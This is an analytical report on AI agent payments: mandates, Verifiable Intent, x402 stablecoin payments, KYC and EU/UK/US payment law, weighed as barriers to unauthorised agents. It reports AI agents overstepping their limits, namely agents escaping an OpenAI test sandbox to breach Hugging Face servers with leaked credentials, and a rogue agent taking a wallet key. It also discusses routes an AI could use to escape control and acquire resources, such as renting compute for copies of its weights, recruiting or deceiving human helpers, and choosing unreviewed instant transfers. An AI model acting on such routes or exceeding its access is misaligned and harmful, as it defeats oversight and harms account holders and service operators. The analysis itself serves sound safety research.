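Banks and card networks also need evidence of the user's permission, including for purchases that don't use AP2. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to provide it. Verifiable Intent is a signed record that links a user to a cryptographic key, usually one protected by the user's device, and sets out what the agent may do. A merchant and a bank can each see the parts they need and check them without relying on another company's private logs.

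The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that promotes passkeys and other replacements for passwords. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says AP2 defines how companies express and share a user's permission, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it afterwards. The two standards work together, but Verifiable Intent also works with other payment protocols.

Google and Mastercard have handed both standards to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are to develop them further but have not yet produced a finished standard. Kaushik argues that without common rules, companies would build incompatible systems that each represent consent differently. A shared standard would also make AP2's weak points easier to fix. For example, it could require credential providers to reject reused mandates.

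On 17 September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a person can give to an AI agent, as Sataua reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). The agent can then buy things online without asking before each purchase. The cardholder can limit the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout.

Those controls resemble the limits in an open mandate. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet ask for approval every time, but on Mastercard's card, approval is a setting that the cardholder can leave off.

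It is less clear what happens when the agent makes a mistake. Mastercard told Sataua that shoppers would have the same protections as with any card purchase, and that Verifiable Intent could help settle disputes. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard again pointed to the Verifiable Intent record and didn't name anyone. A record can prove that the agent broke its instructions, but payment law and the card networks' rules have to determine who bears the loss.

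Visa is preparing for similar purchases through its Agentic Ready programme. It has also announced Visa Intelligent Commerce, a shopping and payment product that it says it is still deploying. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide, a payments company, described the competition to Sataua as a "land grab for infrastructure standards", because whoever sets the standards could keep the business for decades. That gives card companies a reason to offer purchases without approval well before many customers ask for them.

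### Few people have handed over the final click

Mastercard has said that the volume of agents' purchases is not yet significant. AP2 appears to be at an even earlier stage, since in August 2026 Aviv and colleagues couldn't find a complete public deployment to test.

Shoppers also seem reluctant. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers commissioned by ACI Worldwide, only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with an AI buying on their behalf at all. They were more interested in help finding bargains. According to Sataua, 35% chose price-drop alerts among the features they valued most, and the same share chose comparisons between retailers.

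The 7% figure is weak evidence about shopping in general. ACI Worldwide has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey measured what people said they would do, mostly with a kind of service they had probably never used. Fashion may also be an especially poor test, because many people enjoy choosing clothes and might feel differently about buying something like printer ink.

Shops and banks have a reason to keep the ordinary checkout as long as most people want to approve their purchases. But an unauthorised agent needs access to only one account whose owner has stopped approving each purchase. If 7% of a million shoppers did so, there would be 70,000 such accounts to look for, and their spending limits would matter more than their rarity.

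## x402, Agent Pay for Machines and purchases without an account

A mandate lets an agent buy something while its user is away, but the user must already have a means of payment on file. Software that buys from other software usually needs more setup. To use a paid data service, for example, a developer signs up, accepts a contract, enters a card number and receives an API key, a secret string that the software sends with every request so that the seller knows whom to bill. x402, an open protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, replaces these steps with a payment attached to the request.

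The name x402 comes from the status codes that web servers send with their replies, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402 means "Payment Required". It has been in the web's standards since 1997, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), but went unused for more than twenty years because no payment system could handle sums small enough for a single page.

### Stablecoins and wallets

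x402 doesn't prescribe one kind of money. Mastercard's Jorn Lambert described it to Roberts as a messaging language that works for a credit card, a debit card or whatever else the buyer and seller agree on. So far, though, nearly every payment has used a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer undertakes to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The main one is USDC, from the company Circle. Fees explain much of this. OpenZeppelin (2026) puts the minimum fee on a card payment at $0.30, which rules out cards for a purchase of one cent.

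A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. It records which address holds each token. Most x402 payments run on Base, a blockchain operated by Coinbase. A crypto wallet controls an address through a private key, and anyone who can sign with that key can move the tokens. A program can create a wallet in a moment, just as it can create a key pair for Web Bot Auth. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Reports First ‘AI to AI’ Token Purchase*.

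### A one-cent weather forecast

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) uses the example of an agent that needs a forecast from a weather service charging one cent. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent requests the forecast, as a browser would request a page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), these include the token it accepts, the amount, the address to pay and a nonce.
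3. The agent's wallet signs permission for that transfer. The agent's software repeats the request with the signed permission attached.
4. The server checks the signed permission, or has a company called a facilitator do so.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. The server sends the forecast, along with details of the payment.

The protocol separates checking a payment (step 4) from collecting it (step 5), so a seller can deliver as soon as the check succeeds and collect afterwards. This is faster, but the seller takes on some risk. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* describes how a buyer can send the same signed payment several times and receive several deliveries if the server doesn't record the payment before releasing the goods.

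No person takes part in any of these steps. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* lists account set-up, API keys and human approval among the hurdles that x402 bypasses. Each of them gave the seller something:

| Step that disappears | What it gave the seller | What the seller gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | A name, or at least an email address | A wallet address |
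| Contract | Someone who had accepted the terms | No signed agreement |
| Card entry | A payer whom a bank had identified | A signature from a wallet |
| API key | A way to cut the customer off | An address to block, which the buyer can replace |

Removing the card probably matters most, because a bank has usually verified the cardholder's identity, while many sign-up forms require little more than a working email address.

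*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) notes that anyone can build a client, a server or a facilitator, and expects that agents can easily set these up themselves. An agent could therefore earn tokens by selling, as well as spend them.

### Nine payments from one budget

Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 and demonstrated it that autumn at Cloudflare Connect, a conference. The fullest account is in The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026). Hype, a marketing agency, approved a budget and gave an AI agent a sample assignment, to prepare a launch campaign for a protein bar. The agent bought social media research from AIsa and eight campaign images through Cloudflare AI Gateway. It made nine payments, presumably one for the research and one for each image.

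Hype didn't need a customer account with either supplier. PSM, a Ukrainian publication, reports that the purchases also required no separate invoices or API keys. Coinbase provided the technology for funding the agent's wallet, and payments settled on Base. BVNK, a stablecoin company that Mastercard had acquired in August, could pay the sellers in ordinary currency or stablecoins, whichever they preferred.

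The agent paid with vouchers. According to etailment's *Mastercard* (2026), a voucher is a signed record that is valid only within the permissions and spending limits approved beforehand. The supplier checks the voucher and delivers before receiving the money. It can later redeem several vouchers together, which makes small payments worth processing.

A supplier that accepts a voucher is giving the agent a little credit. It needs to know that the money will be there later, so someone has to stop the agent from signing vouchers for more than its budget. The same problem arises when an agent reuses a mandate. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines*. Whoever backs that guarantee would pay for any overspending, so they have a strong reason to track the total value of the vouchers an agent signs.

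Mastercard's product page for *Agent Pay for Machines* uses the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, then presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner can see what the agent intends to buy and from whom, but approving a plan gives the owner much less control than approving each purchase.

In both examples, the account has largely moved from the supplier to the payment system, which identifies the customer so that the supplier doesn't have to. Mastercard (2026) states that every agent has a credential, that software enforces the limits set by the organisation, and that the participants are verified. In a separate pilot in Singapore with Ant International, an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. The Paypers reports that each transaction in the system creates a record for auditors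 and that merchants can identify the business an agent is acting for. In that respect, a supplier may know more about its customer than it would from an ordinary sign-up form.

Mastercard has given developers early access to the pilot but hasn't released the product commercially. The demonstration therefore shows that the parts work together, but not that they would stop an agent from getting around them.

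### A known business or only a key

An agent can also use x402 without Mastercard, from a wallet that needs only its key to authorize a payment. The seller receives a valid payment either way, but the checks on it differ.

| | Agent Pay for Machines | Wallet controlled only by its key |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A business puts up the budget | Anyone can send tokens to the address |
| Spending limit | Rules set by the business | The wallet's balance |
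| Conversion to ordinary money | The payment system can do it for the seller | Usually requires an exchange |
| Freezing | The business or a payment company can stop the agent | Circle can freeze USDC |
| Tracing | Records name the business | A public record shows addresses without names |

An agent with no principal must first find a way to fund its new wallet. Coinbase has made this easy for authorised agents. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables AI Agents to Access On-Chain Financial Tools* describes a 2025 tool that creates a wallet with just an email address and, in some regions, includes a way to buy tokens. An agent with no principal can get an email address fairly easily, but to buy tokens it needs ordinary money, which usually comes from someone's card or bank account. It can avoid buying tokens if a person sends it some, or if it steals them or earns them by selling something.

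Converting tokens back into ordinary money anonymously is harder, because exchanges generally have to identify their customers. This is a serious obstacle for an agent paying rent or wages in dollars, but it doesn't affect payments to suppliers that accept USDC. The identity checks will therefore offer less protection as more suppliers accept it.

Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC. A single company could therefore freeze almost any agent's balance. But Circle would first need a reason to look at the address, and by then the agent could have spent the money or exchanged it for a token with no issuer. An agent that made the exchange would lose access to most of its suppliers, since nearly every merchant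 that Hodge examined asks for USDC.

The blockchain keeps a permanent public record of each settled transfer, but to trace a payment, an investigator still has to connect the address to a person or a computer. Some registries let people claim ownership of an agent's address, but Hodge notes that these claims are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them. He also points out that the payments are too small for monitoring systems that look for large sums and too numerous for systems designed around human habits. If a seller redeems vouchers in batches, the blockchain may show only a combined payment, and the details stay in the companies' own records.

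An agent can use a wallet without holding its key. Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets* describes a system in which the agent proposes a transfer and the user approves it in a separate window after seeing a simulation of the result. This restores consent, but the user has to approve every transfer. If the agent has the key, or obtains someone else's, as a rogue OpenAI agent reportedly did in October 2026, the wallet's balance is the only limit on spending that doesn't depend on someone noticing.

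Automatic refills weaken that limit. If software adds $20 whenever the balance reaches zero, an agent that exceeds its permission can spend $20 as often as the refill allows.

### How many of the payments are purchases by agents

In October 2026, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments made on Base over 16 months (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). More than 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news report on the same analysis, stresses that the 138 million are payments, not users or dollars.

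x402 payments aren't necessarily purchases by agents. Anyone can write a script that pays through x402, and a developer testing a server can pay themselves a thousand times in an afternoon. Hodge tried to filter out such activity from 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, that known facilitators had processed on Base and two other blockchains since May 2025. He excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half of the original value.

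Even the remaining payments could come from ordinary scheduled software, so Hodge applied two tests for agents. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. By the looser test, 7.5% looked like agents' spending, and by the stricter test, 0.6% did. Those shares come to about $1.9 million and $154,000 over 16 months, out of the $52.7 million he started with.

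The tests could miss real agents because, as Hodge acknowledges, an agent that buys the same one-cent forecast all day looks like a script. They could also count a script as an agent if it happens to buy things at different prices. Large changes in what people buy are another problem with the total, and better tests for agents wouldn't solve it. In late 2025, much of the money went into speculation, apparently including the creation of meme tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of it went through a single payment contract, and AI services became prominent again only in the middle of the year.

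Published figures for x402 also contradict each other. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives about 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days in July. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million payments worth $367,950 for the week of 17 August and calls this the highest weekly count of the year, but 30 days at that rate would produce only about 37 million payments. Polygon's *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines* (2026) claims that 95% of all x402 payments settle on Polygon's blockchain, but gives a total of just over 15.5 million payments to date. Chainalysis had already counted more than 100 million on Base, so the 95% could at most describe a short period.

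Part of the confusion arises because, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment in USDC looks identical on a blockchain to any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed permission. A tracker that counts all such transfers therefore gives an upper bound on x402 payments in USDC. Hodge avoids some of this overcounting by including only payments through known facilitators, but he misses payments through any he doesn't know about.

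Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days at the end of 2025 to 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. People seem to be creating wallets specifically for these purchases. This suggests that an unauthorised agent could spend money very soon after getting it, leaving Circle or anyone else little opportunity to intervene.

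Chainalysis also reports that 89.3% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% for those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. These figures are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they look, because they cover only wallets that made payments on at least two different days. They exclude developers who tried x402 once and gave up.

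### Buying model access and computing power

According to FintecDaily, Chainalysis found that access to AI models is the largest category of x402 purchases, followed by data and search. An answer from a model might cost two cents, and a piece of generated code eight cents. Agents can also buy computing power, which Coinbase listed first among the things they could now buy for themselves when it announced its 2025 wallet tool.

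It is less clear who sells the model access. Of the payments for it that Chainalysis could locate, 88.1% came from wallets linked to the United States. FintecDaily connects this with the market position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the percentage describes buyers and doesn't show whether those three companies accept x402. China's share was only 0.1%. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, suggests this is because Chinese developers can run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own hardware, so they have less need to pay for outside access.

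An x402 seller could also be a reseller that opens an ordinary account with a model developer, passes whatever checks the developer requires and sells the model's answers for tokens. The developer would know the reseller but not the agent, much as a website that accepts signed requests may know only the company that runs the browser.

Renting a computer gives an unauthorised agent much more freedom than buying answers from another company's model. An agent that buys answers depends on that company, which can refuse harmful requests, keep logs and cut off the account sending them. On a rented computer, the agent could run an open model, or a copy of itself if it had also obtained its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

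Suppose that running such a copy takes eight AI chips and that each costs $3 an hour to rent. Both figures are assumptions. The agent would pay $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. Hodge estimates that the likely agents he found were spending less than that in total, about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His estimate doesn't rule out an agent supporting itself in this way, because his tests exclude any payer whose payments average a dollar or more, such as an agent that paid for its computers by the hour.

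Spending $17,500 wouldn't necessarily stand out in the overall figures either. Bitcoinist reported that x402 handled $1.1 million in 30 days in the spring of 2026, and $17,500 is less than 2% of that. But training a new leading model would probably cost more than all the money Hodge found in x402 since the protocol began, and no seller could overlook an order of that size.

### Which sellers still ask for identity

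Sellers using Agent Pay for Machines can find out which business they are dealing with. Outside it, x402 lets sellers choose whether to identify their buyers. The large cloud companies and model developers ordinarily sell through accounts, where a person or company accepts terms and pays by card or invoice. An agent that has only a wallet is more likely to buy from smaller sellers and resellers. There seem to be no public figures on how much computing power these sellers offer to buyers they can't identify, and that amount matters more to the argument from friction than the 138 million payments do.

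A seller that accepts x402 can still ask for a name. It could require an account for purchases over $100 while selling one-cent forecasts to anyone, or refuse wallets with no history. A facilitator could also refuse payments from addresses linked to a theft. An agent could build up a history by making small purchases over time, but a stolen wallet would be less useful once its owner had reported it.

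Apart from any legal duty, sellers of computing power have had two practical reasons to identify customers. They want to get paid, and they need someone to contact when a customer misuses their machines. Payment in advance removes the first reason, but a company that rents out servers still receives the complaints when one of them sends spam or attacks a hospital, and other networks may start blocking the company's addresses. If the company knows the customer only by a wallet address, it can shut down the server and keep the money already paid, but it can't stop the same agent from returning with a new wallet.

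## Identity checks and payment law that still require a person

Anti-money-laundering laws in most countries require banks to establish who their customers are, and European law also requires them to confirm that the account holder approves most electronic payments. These checks are the best evidence that some friction will last, because banks can't legally drop them. Other businesses have more choice: a company that rents out servers can decide whether to ask for a customer's name, and a shop can remove its CAPTCHA if it decides that agents are good for business.

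### How a bank establishes who its customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules differ between countries, but opening a personal account online usually goes like this:

1. **Details.** The applicant gives a name, date of birth and address, and often a tax number.
2. **Documents.** The applicant photographs a passport or identity card. The bank examines its security features and may compare the details with outside records.
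3. **Live-person check.** The applicant films their own face. Software compares it with the photograph in the document and looks for signs of a mask, a replayed recording or a generated video.
4. **Screening.** The bank compares the name with sanctions lists and asks what the account is for.
5. **Monitoring.** Once the account is open, the bank watches the payments and updates its information from time to time.

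A generated face might get an agent past the live-person check, but the face also has to match an identity document, and the document should match a real record. An agent therefore needs a real person's identity, with or without that person's knowledge.

For a company account, the bank asks for the company's registration and the names of its directors. It also has to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The usual threshold is a stake of about 25%. If another company holds the shares, the bank has to trace the ownership back until it reaches human beings. If nobody's stake is large enough, the bank typically records a senior manager as the beneficial owner.

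An agent with no principal might manage to register a company online, but it can't be the beneficial owner. It has to name a person, and the bank then checks that person. This is probably the hardest check such an agent would face online.

Banks may automate their own side of identity checks. The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body, lists five promising uses of agents in banking, including guiding customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It also says safe deployment requires "human in command" checkpoints for critical decisions.

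### What an agent with a principal still faces

An agent with a principal skips the first four steps because its principal has already completed them. The bank knows who owns the account and doesn't need to know anything about the agent. KYC therefore doesn't stop such an agent from exceeding its permission, although it does give investigators the account owner's name.

Monitoring is the exception, since it applies to every payment whoever makes it, but it relies heavily on people's habits. An International Monetary Fund paper, described in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, warns that fraud models built on human behaviour become ineffective when agents start the payments. For example, ten orders from ten shops at four in the morning used to suggest a thief, but they will be much weaker evidence of theft once honest customers have agents that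 shop overnight.

The EU is about to replace its payment rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. Under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, a bank that suspects fraud should normally contact the customer before deciding whether to refuse the payment, which involves a person in the decision. This duty doesn't apply to instant transfers because they have to arrive within ten seconds, so the bank's software has to decide without the customer. An agent that has taken over an account would presumably prefer instant transfers for this reason. The text also warns banks that a payment isn't suspicious merely because it is unusual.

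Other parts of the text would make things harder for an agent. Banks will have to share data about suspected fraud with each other, so if an agent fails at one bank, the next may already have been warned. They also have to report suspicious payments to the authorities and mustn't tell the customer, so an agent that keeps trying may not know it has been noticed.

### Two proofs, one amount and one payee

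Strong customer authentication is the European rule that many electronic payments need two independent proofs that the payer is the account holder. Each proof must be something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The two proofs normally have to come from different categories, so a password and a PIN don't count as two. The new regulation would allow two proofs from the last category if the bank can show they are independent.

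For an online payment, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If someone approves a €110 payment to a shoe shop, nobody can use that approval to send €150 or to pay a different shop.

Under the compromise text, a bank must ask for both proofs for payments and also when a customer logs in or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud, such as changing the password, raising a spending limit or creating a substitute card number for a digital wallet. This helps stop an agent from exceeding its permission, because an agent with a €120 limit can't simply log in and raise it.

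*E-mail alert* (2025), from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, summarises a joint study with the European Central Bank. The study confirmed that the requirement has helped to reduce fraud, but also found that fraudsters were adapting.

Strong customer authentication doesn't prove that a human supplied the proofs, because an agent that knows the password and can read the codes sent to the phone can supply both. A fingerprint check is harder for software to pass, unless the agent controls the device that reports the result.

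### Whether a purchase under preset limits fits

Suppose a user in Europe asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most €120 from any of several shops. The user approved the €120 limit with both proofs but isn't present when the agent finds a pair for €110. The approval wasn't tied to this amount or shop, so the bank has to authenticate the user again unless an exception applies. The figures below come from the technical standards now in force.

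| Exception | When the payment can go ahead without new proofs | The €110 shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Up to €30, and only for a handful of payments in a row | Too expensive |
| Recurring payment | Same amount to the same payee, after an authenticated first payment | Not recurring |
| Trusted payee | The customer has already put the shop on a list at the bank, using both proofs | Works if the shop is on the list |
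| Low risk | Up to €500, if the provider's fraud rate is low enough and the payment looks safe | Possible |
| Payment started by the merchant | The customer authenticated an agreement with that merchant and takes no part in the payment | Doubtful |

Zammit and Savona, lawyers who have summarised the compromise text, expect it to clarify the exemptions for low-value payments, trusted payees and low-risk payments. All the exemptions are optional, so a bank can still ask for the two proofs if a payment looks suspicious.

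The merchant exception, which lets a streaming service charge a card every month, is hard to apply to an agent's purchase. It covers only payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". An agent that picks the shoes and places the order is acting for the payer, so it is hard to argue that the payer isn't involved. The exception also requires the customer to have an agreement with that particular merchant, and here the user didn't know which shop the agent would choose.

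European law lets a customer approve a payment before the exact amount is known. A hotel or petrol station can have the bank block a sum that the customer agreed to and charge the real price later. The new regulation would also let a bank make recurring transfers of varying size without asking the customer to authenticate each one, if the customer has authenticated an agreement that sets out when and how the amounts can change. In all of these cases, the customer knows who will get the money. The rules therefore work fairly well for an agent that pays the electricity bill, but an agent that searches the web for bargains mostly depends on its purchases being judged low-risk.

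### What the authorities have said

The Council adopted its position on the new regulation on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic committee then approved the package, and the full Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the rules would apply only from late 2028 or 2029, and until then a 2015 directive continues to govern agent payments in the EU.

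The European Banking Authority will write the detailed exemptions, which it has to base on the fraud risk, the amount or recurrence, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. None of these criteria concerns whether an agent placed the order, but the first two could probably justify an exemption for small purchases by agents. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, thinks agent payments are permissible in Europe in principle and that specific guidance may come later.

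Britain is moving faster. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, said it would consider whether the rules need to change for agents, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July, HM Treasury asked in *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026) whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating. Linklaters (2026) reports that the government also plans to move the authentication rules from legislation into the FCA's rulebook, which should make them easier to change. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) describes a planned "trust framework" covering liability and "Know Your Agent" protocols, which would check an agent's identity much as KYC checks a customer's.

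The FCA's November guidance is more cautious. The regulator asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A regulated firm stays responsible for compliance even if another company built the AI system.

GoCardless, a payment company, has tested agent-led donations with the FCA's support. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an agent that talked to donors to the food bank charity Trussell and set up recurring donations inside the chat. GoCardless calls this the UK's first live agentic account-to-account payment, but the donor still confirmed the payment in a GoCardless checkout.

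US law doesn't specifically address agent payments, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, and the practical rules have come largely from the card networks. If a company lets users buy through agents, Visa requires it to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

If an American tells an agent to buy shoes for at most $120 and it buys a $600 camera, who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid.

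| Payment | The user's own agent oversteps | A stranger's agent uses stolen details |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer by a consumer | The user, unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Mostly the bank, if the user reports it quickly |
| Credit card | Probably the user, who may be able to dispute the purchase and leave the merchant with the loss | The card issuer or merchant, apart from at most $50 |
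| Wire transfer or business payment | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | Usually the customer, on the same condition |

The first row follows from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. If a consumer gives someone the means to make payments, the law treats that person's payments as authorised, even when they go beyond what the consumer wanted. Mondaq applies this to humans and AI alike. A consumer could argue that the regulation refers to a "person" and that software isn't one, but relying on that argument would be risky with $600 at stake.

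A credit card purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent holding the user's card details arguably looks authorised to the shop, whatever the user privately told the agent. The user can still dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

The remaining dispute is between the user and the company behind the agent, and Mondaq considers it the real risk. If the agent buys a camera, the user may claim that it exceeded its authority, and the company may reply that the purchase was covered by the instruction "get me something nice for the marathon". Verifiable Intent, the signed record of the user's instructions, would help establish what the user said. But Mastercard didn't tell Sataua who would pay if the agent had ignored those instructions.

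European banks are more exposed. Under the new regulation, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it has good grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The compromise text describes gross negligence as significant carelessness, such as keeping a card's credentials next to the card where anyone can read them. It isn't clear whether giving credentials to an agent counts as gross negligence. For online payments, the bank generally has to provide the evidence of negligence.

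Before accepting payments from agents, a payment firm must work out how to verify an agent and whether it can ensure that each payment matches the payer's instructions, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). A loss is also harder to divide because, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes, an agent's purchase adds model developers and the businesses that deploy their models to the usual customer, payment firm and merchant.

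### Why a bank would keep asking

Banks that have to refund bad purchases have a financial reason to want a person to approve the exact amount and shop each time, because an approval costs little compared with the refunds. EU law caps what a bank can earn from the shop's side of a consumer debit card payment at 0.2%, or 20 cents on a €100 purchase. If the bank has to refund the full €100 whenever an agent buys wrongly, one such refund in every 500 purchases uses up all of that income. Current EU law also makes the bank bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if it didn't ask for strong customer authentication, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

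US law gives banks less reason to ask users to confirm a payment, because the loss often falls on the user. US banks can still restrict agents' use of their cards, which Mondaq mentions as a way to limit their exposure. Users have the strongest reason to want a final confirmation step, but they may not know it. The FCA's *The Mills Review* found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, with limited awareness that such advice doesn't come with the formal routes to compensation that regulated advice offers.

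Liability gives banks a reason to ask for a person's approval only as long as nobody else offers to cover the loss. If a large AI company promised to refund every mistaken purchase, a bank would have little financial reason to interrupt the customer. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that a UK government plan treats uncertainty about liability as a barrier to adoption. Governments therefore want to remove that uncertainty, which will also remove some of the friction. The European requirement for two proofs of identity is harder to remove because a bank can't contract out of it.

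### Credentials for people, and for agents that people vouch for

Payment law requires a particular person, but many websites only need to check that a user is a person, which was the purpose of CAPTCHAs. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing CAPTCHAs with a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms.

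The one-per-person limit makes it hard to run a million fake accounts. A person could also use the credential to vouch for an agent, to show a website that somebody was behind it. Commercial systems that bind agents to verified people already do something similar, usually with less anonymity than Adler and colleagues proposed. In the EU, payment firms will have to let customers authenticate themselves with the European Digital Identity Wallet, a government-backed app. This ties a payment's approval to someone whose identity a state has checked.

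Privacy is the obvious objection to these credentials. People may doubt that an issuer can't track them, and a government that controls the credentials could use them to shut critics out of public debate. Stronger privacy also weakens the argument from friction, because the better a credential hides its holder, the less it helps anyone trace a person who vouched for a dangerous agent.

Identity checks can also exclude people. According to the compromise text, some Europeans couldn't pay online at all after strong customer authentication was introduced, because they couldn't complete the steps. The new regulation therefore requires free methods that work without a smartphone. If many websites required a personhood credential, they would need to offer similar alternatives, and each one would give an agent another way to try to get through.

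Holders can also lend or sell their credentials. The limit of one per person makes this expensive at scale, since an operator who wants a million accounts has to find a million people, but it hardly affects an agent that wants one account. A website can ban a misused pseudonym, which gives the credential's owner some reason to be careful, but an owner who never uses that website loses nothing.

### When a person passes the check for the agent

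All of these checks require a person, but an agent may be able to find one. The person could be a sympathiser, someone who needs the money, or someone who doesn't know what they are helping with.

Criminals already get around identity checks with other people's help. Money mules let others move funds through their bank accounts, and PwC Legal expects European supervisors to look harder at how firms manage mule accounts in 2026. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans and get jobs at more than 300 companies. Like an agent with no principal, those workers couldn't pass the checks under their own names.

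Criminals routinely get past identity checks by deceiving people into completing them. A victim who believes a caller is from their bank may approve a payment with their own fingerprint and phone. The new EU rules would make banks refund victims of callers who impersonate the bank, but not victims of romance, investment or fake police officer scams. PwC Legal calls AI a "force multiplier" for impersonation, so deceiving people this way will probably get easier.

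The counter-argument therefore refutes the claim that identity checks would stop an AI takeover attempt, but it is weaker against the claim that they would slow one. A helper can take the money and disappear, back out or go to the police. The helper's account also has limits and is monitored, and their name gives investigators a lead.

These risks grow as the agent recruits more people. If, for illustration, each helper had a 2% chance each month of being caught or reporting the scheme, independently of the others, an agent with one helper would have about a 22% chance of exposure within a year. An agent with 50 helpers would have about a 64% chance within the first month.

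However, exposure might not end the attempt. A helper who thinks they work for an online shop will tell the police so, and the police may file the case as ordinary fraud. The helper's name, account and list of payments would give them no reason to suspect an AI system.

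## Which barriers stopped unauthorised agents in 2026

An agent with no principal might have to recruit a person to get a bank account, but the agents known to have acted without permission in 2026 needed much less than that. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed cases in which agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. These cases come closest so far to testing the argument from friction, because the agents encountered real logins, sign-up forms and people.

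These cases are an imperfect test of the friction argument. None of the agents was trying to take power. Most were doing exercises in hacking into practice systems, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Every agent also had a principal that provided its computers, so none had to pay for computing power. An agent starting with nothing would have faced more checks, though it might also have tried harder to stay hidden.

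### Hugging Face: logins that other people had left exposed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments and got software packages from an internal service. OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

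From 8 July, agents used flaws in the package service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. They needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the system.

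The agents met few human checks, because the exposed credentials let them skip the login. OpenAI describes no CAPTCHA, payment or identity document that they needed for the break-in. To store files, they used another person's account at a different company, again with a credential that was already public.

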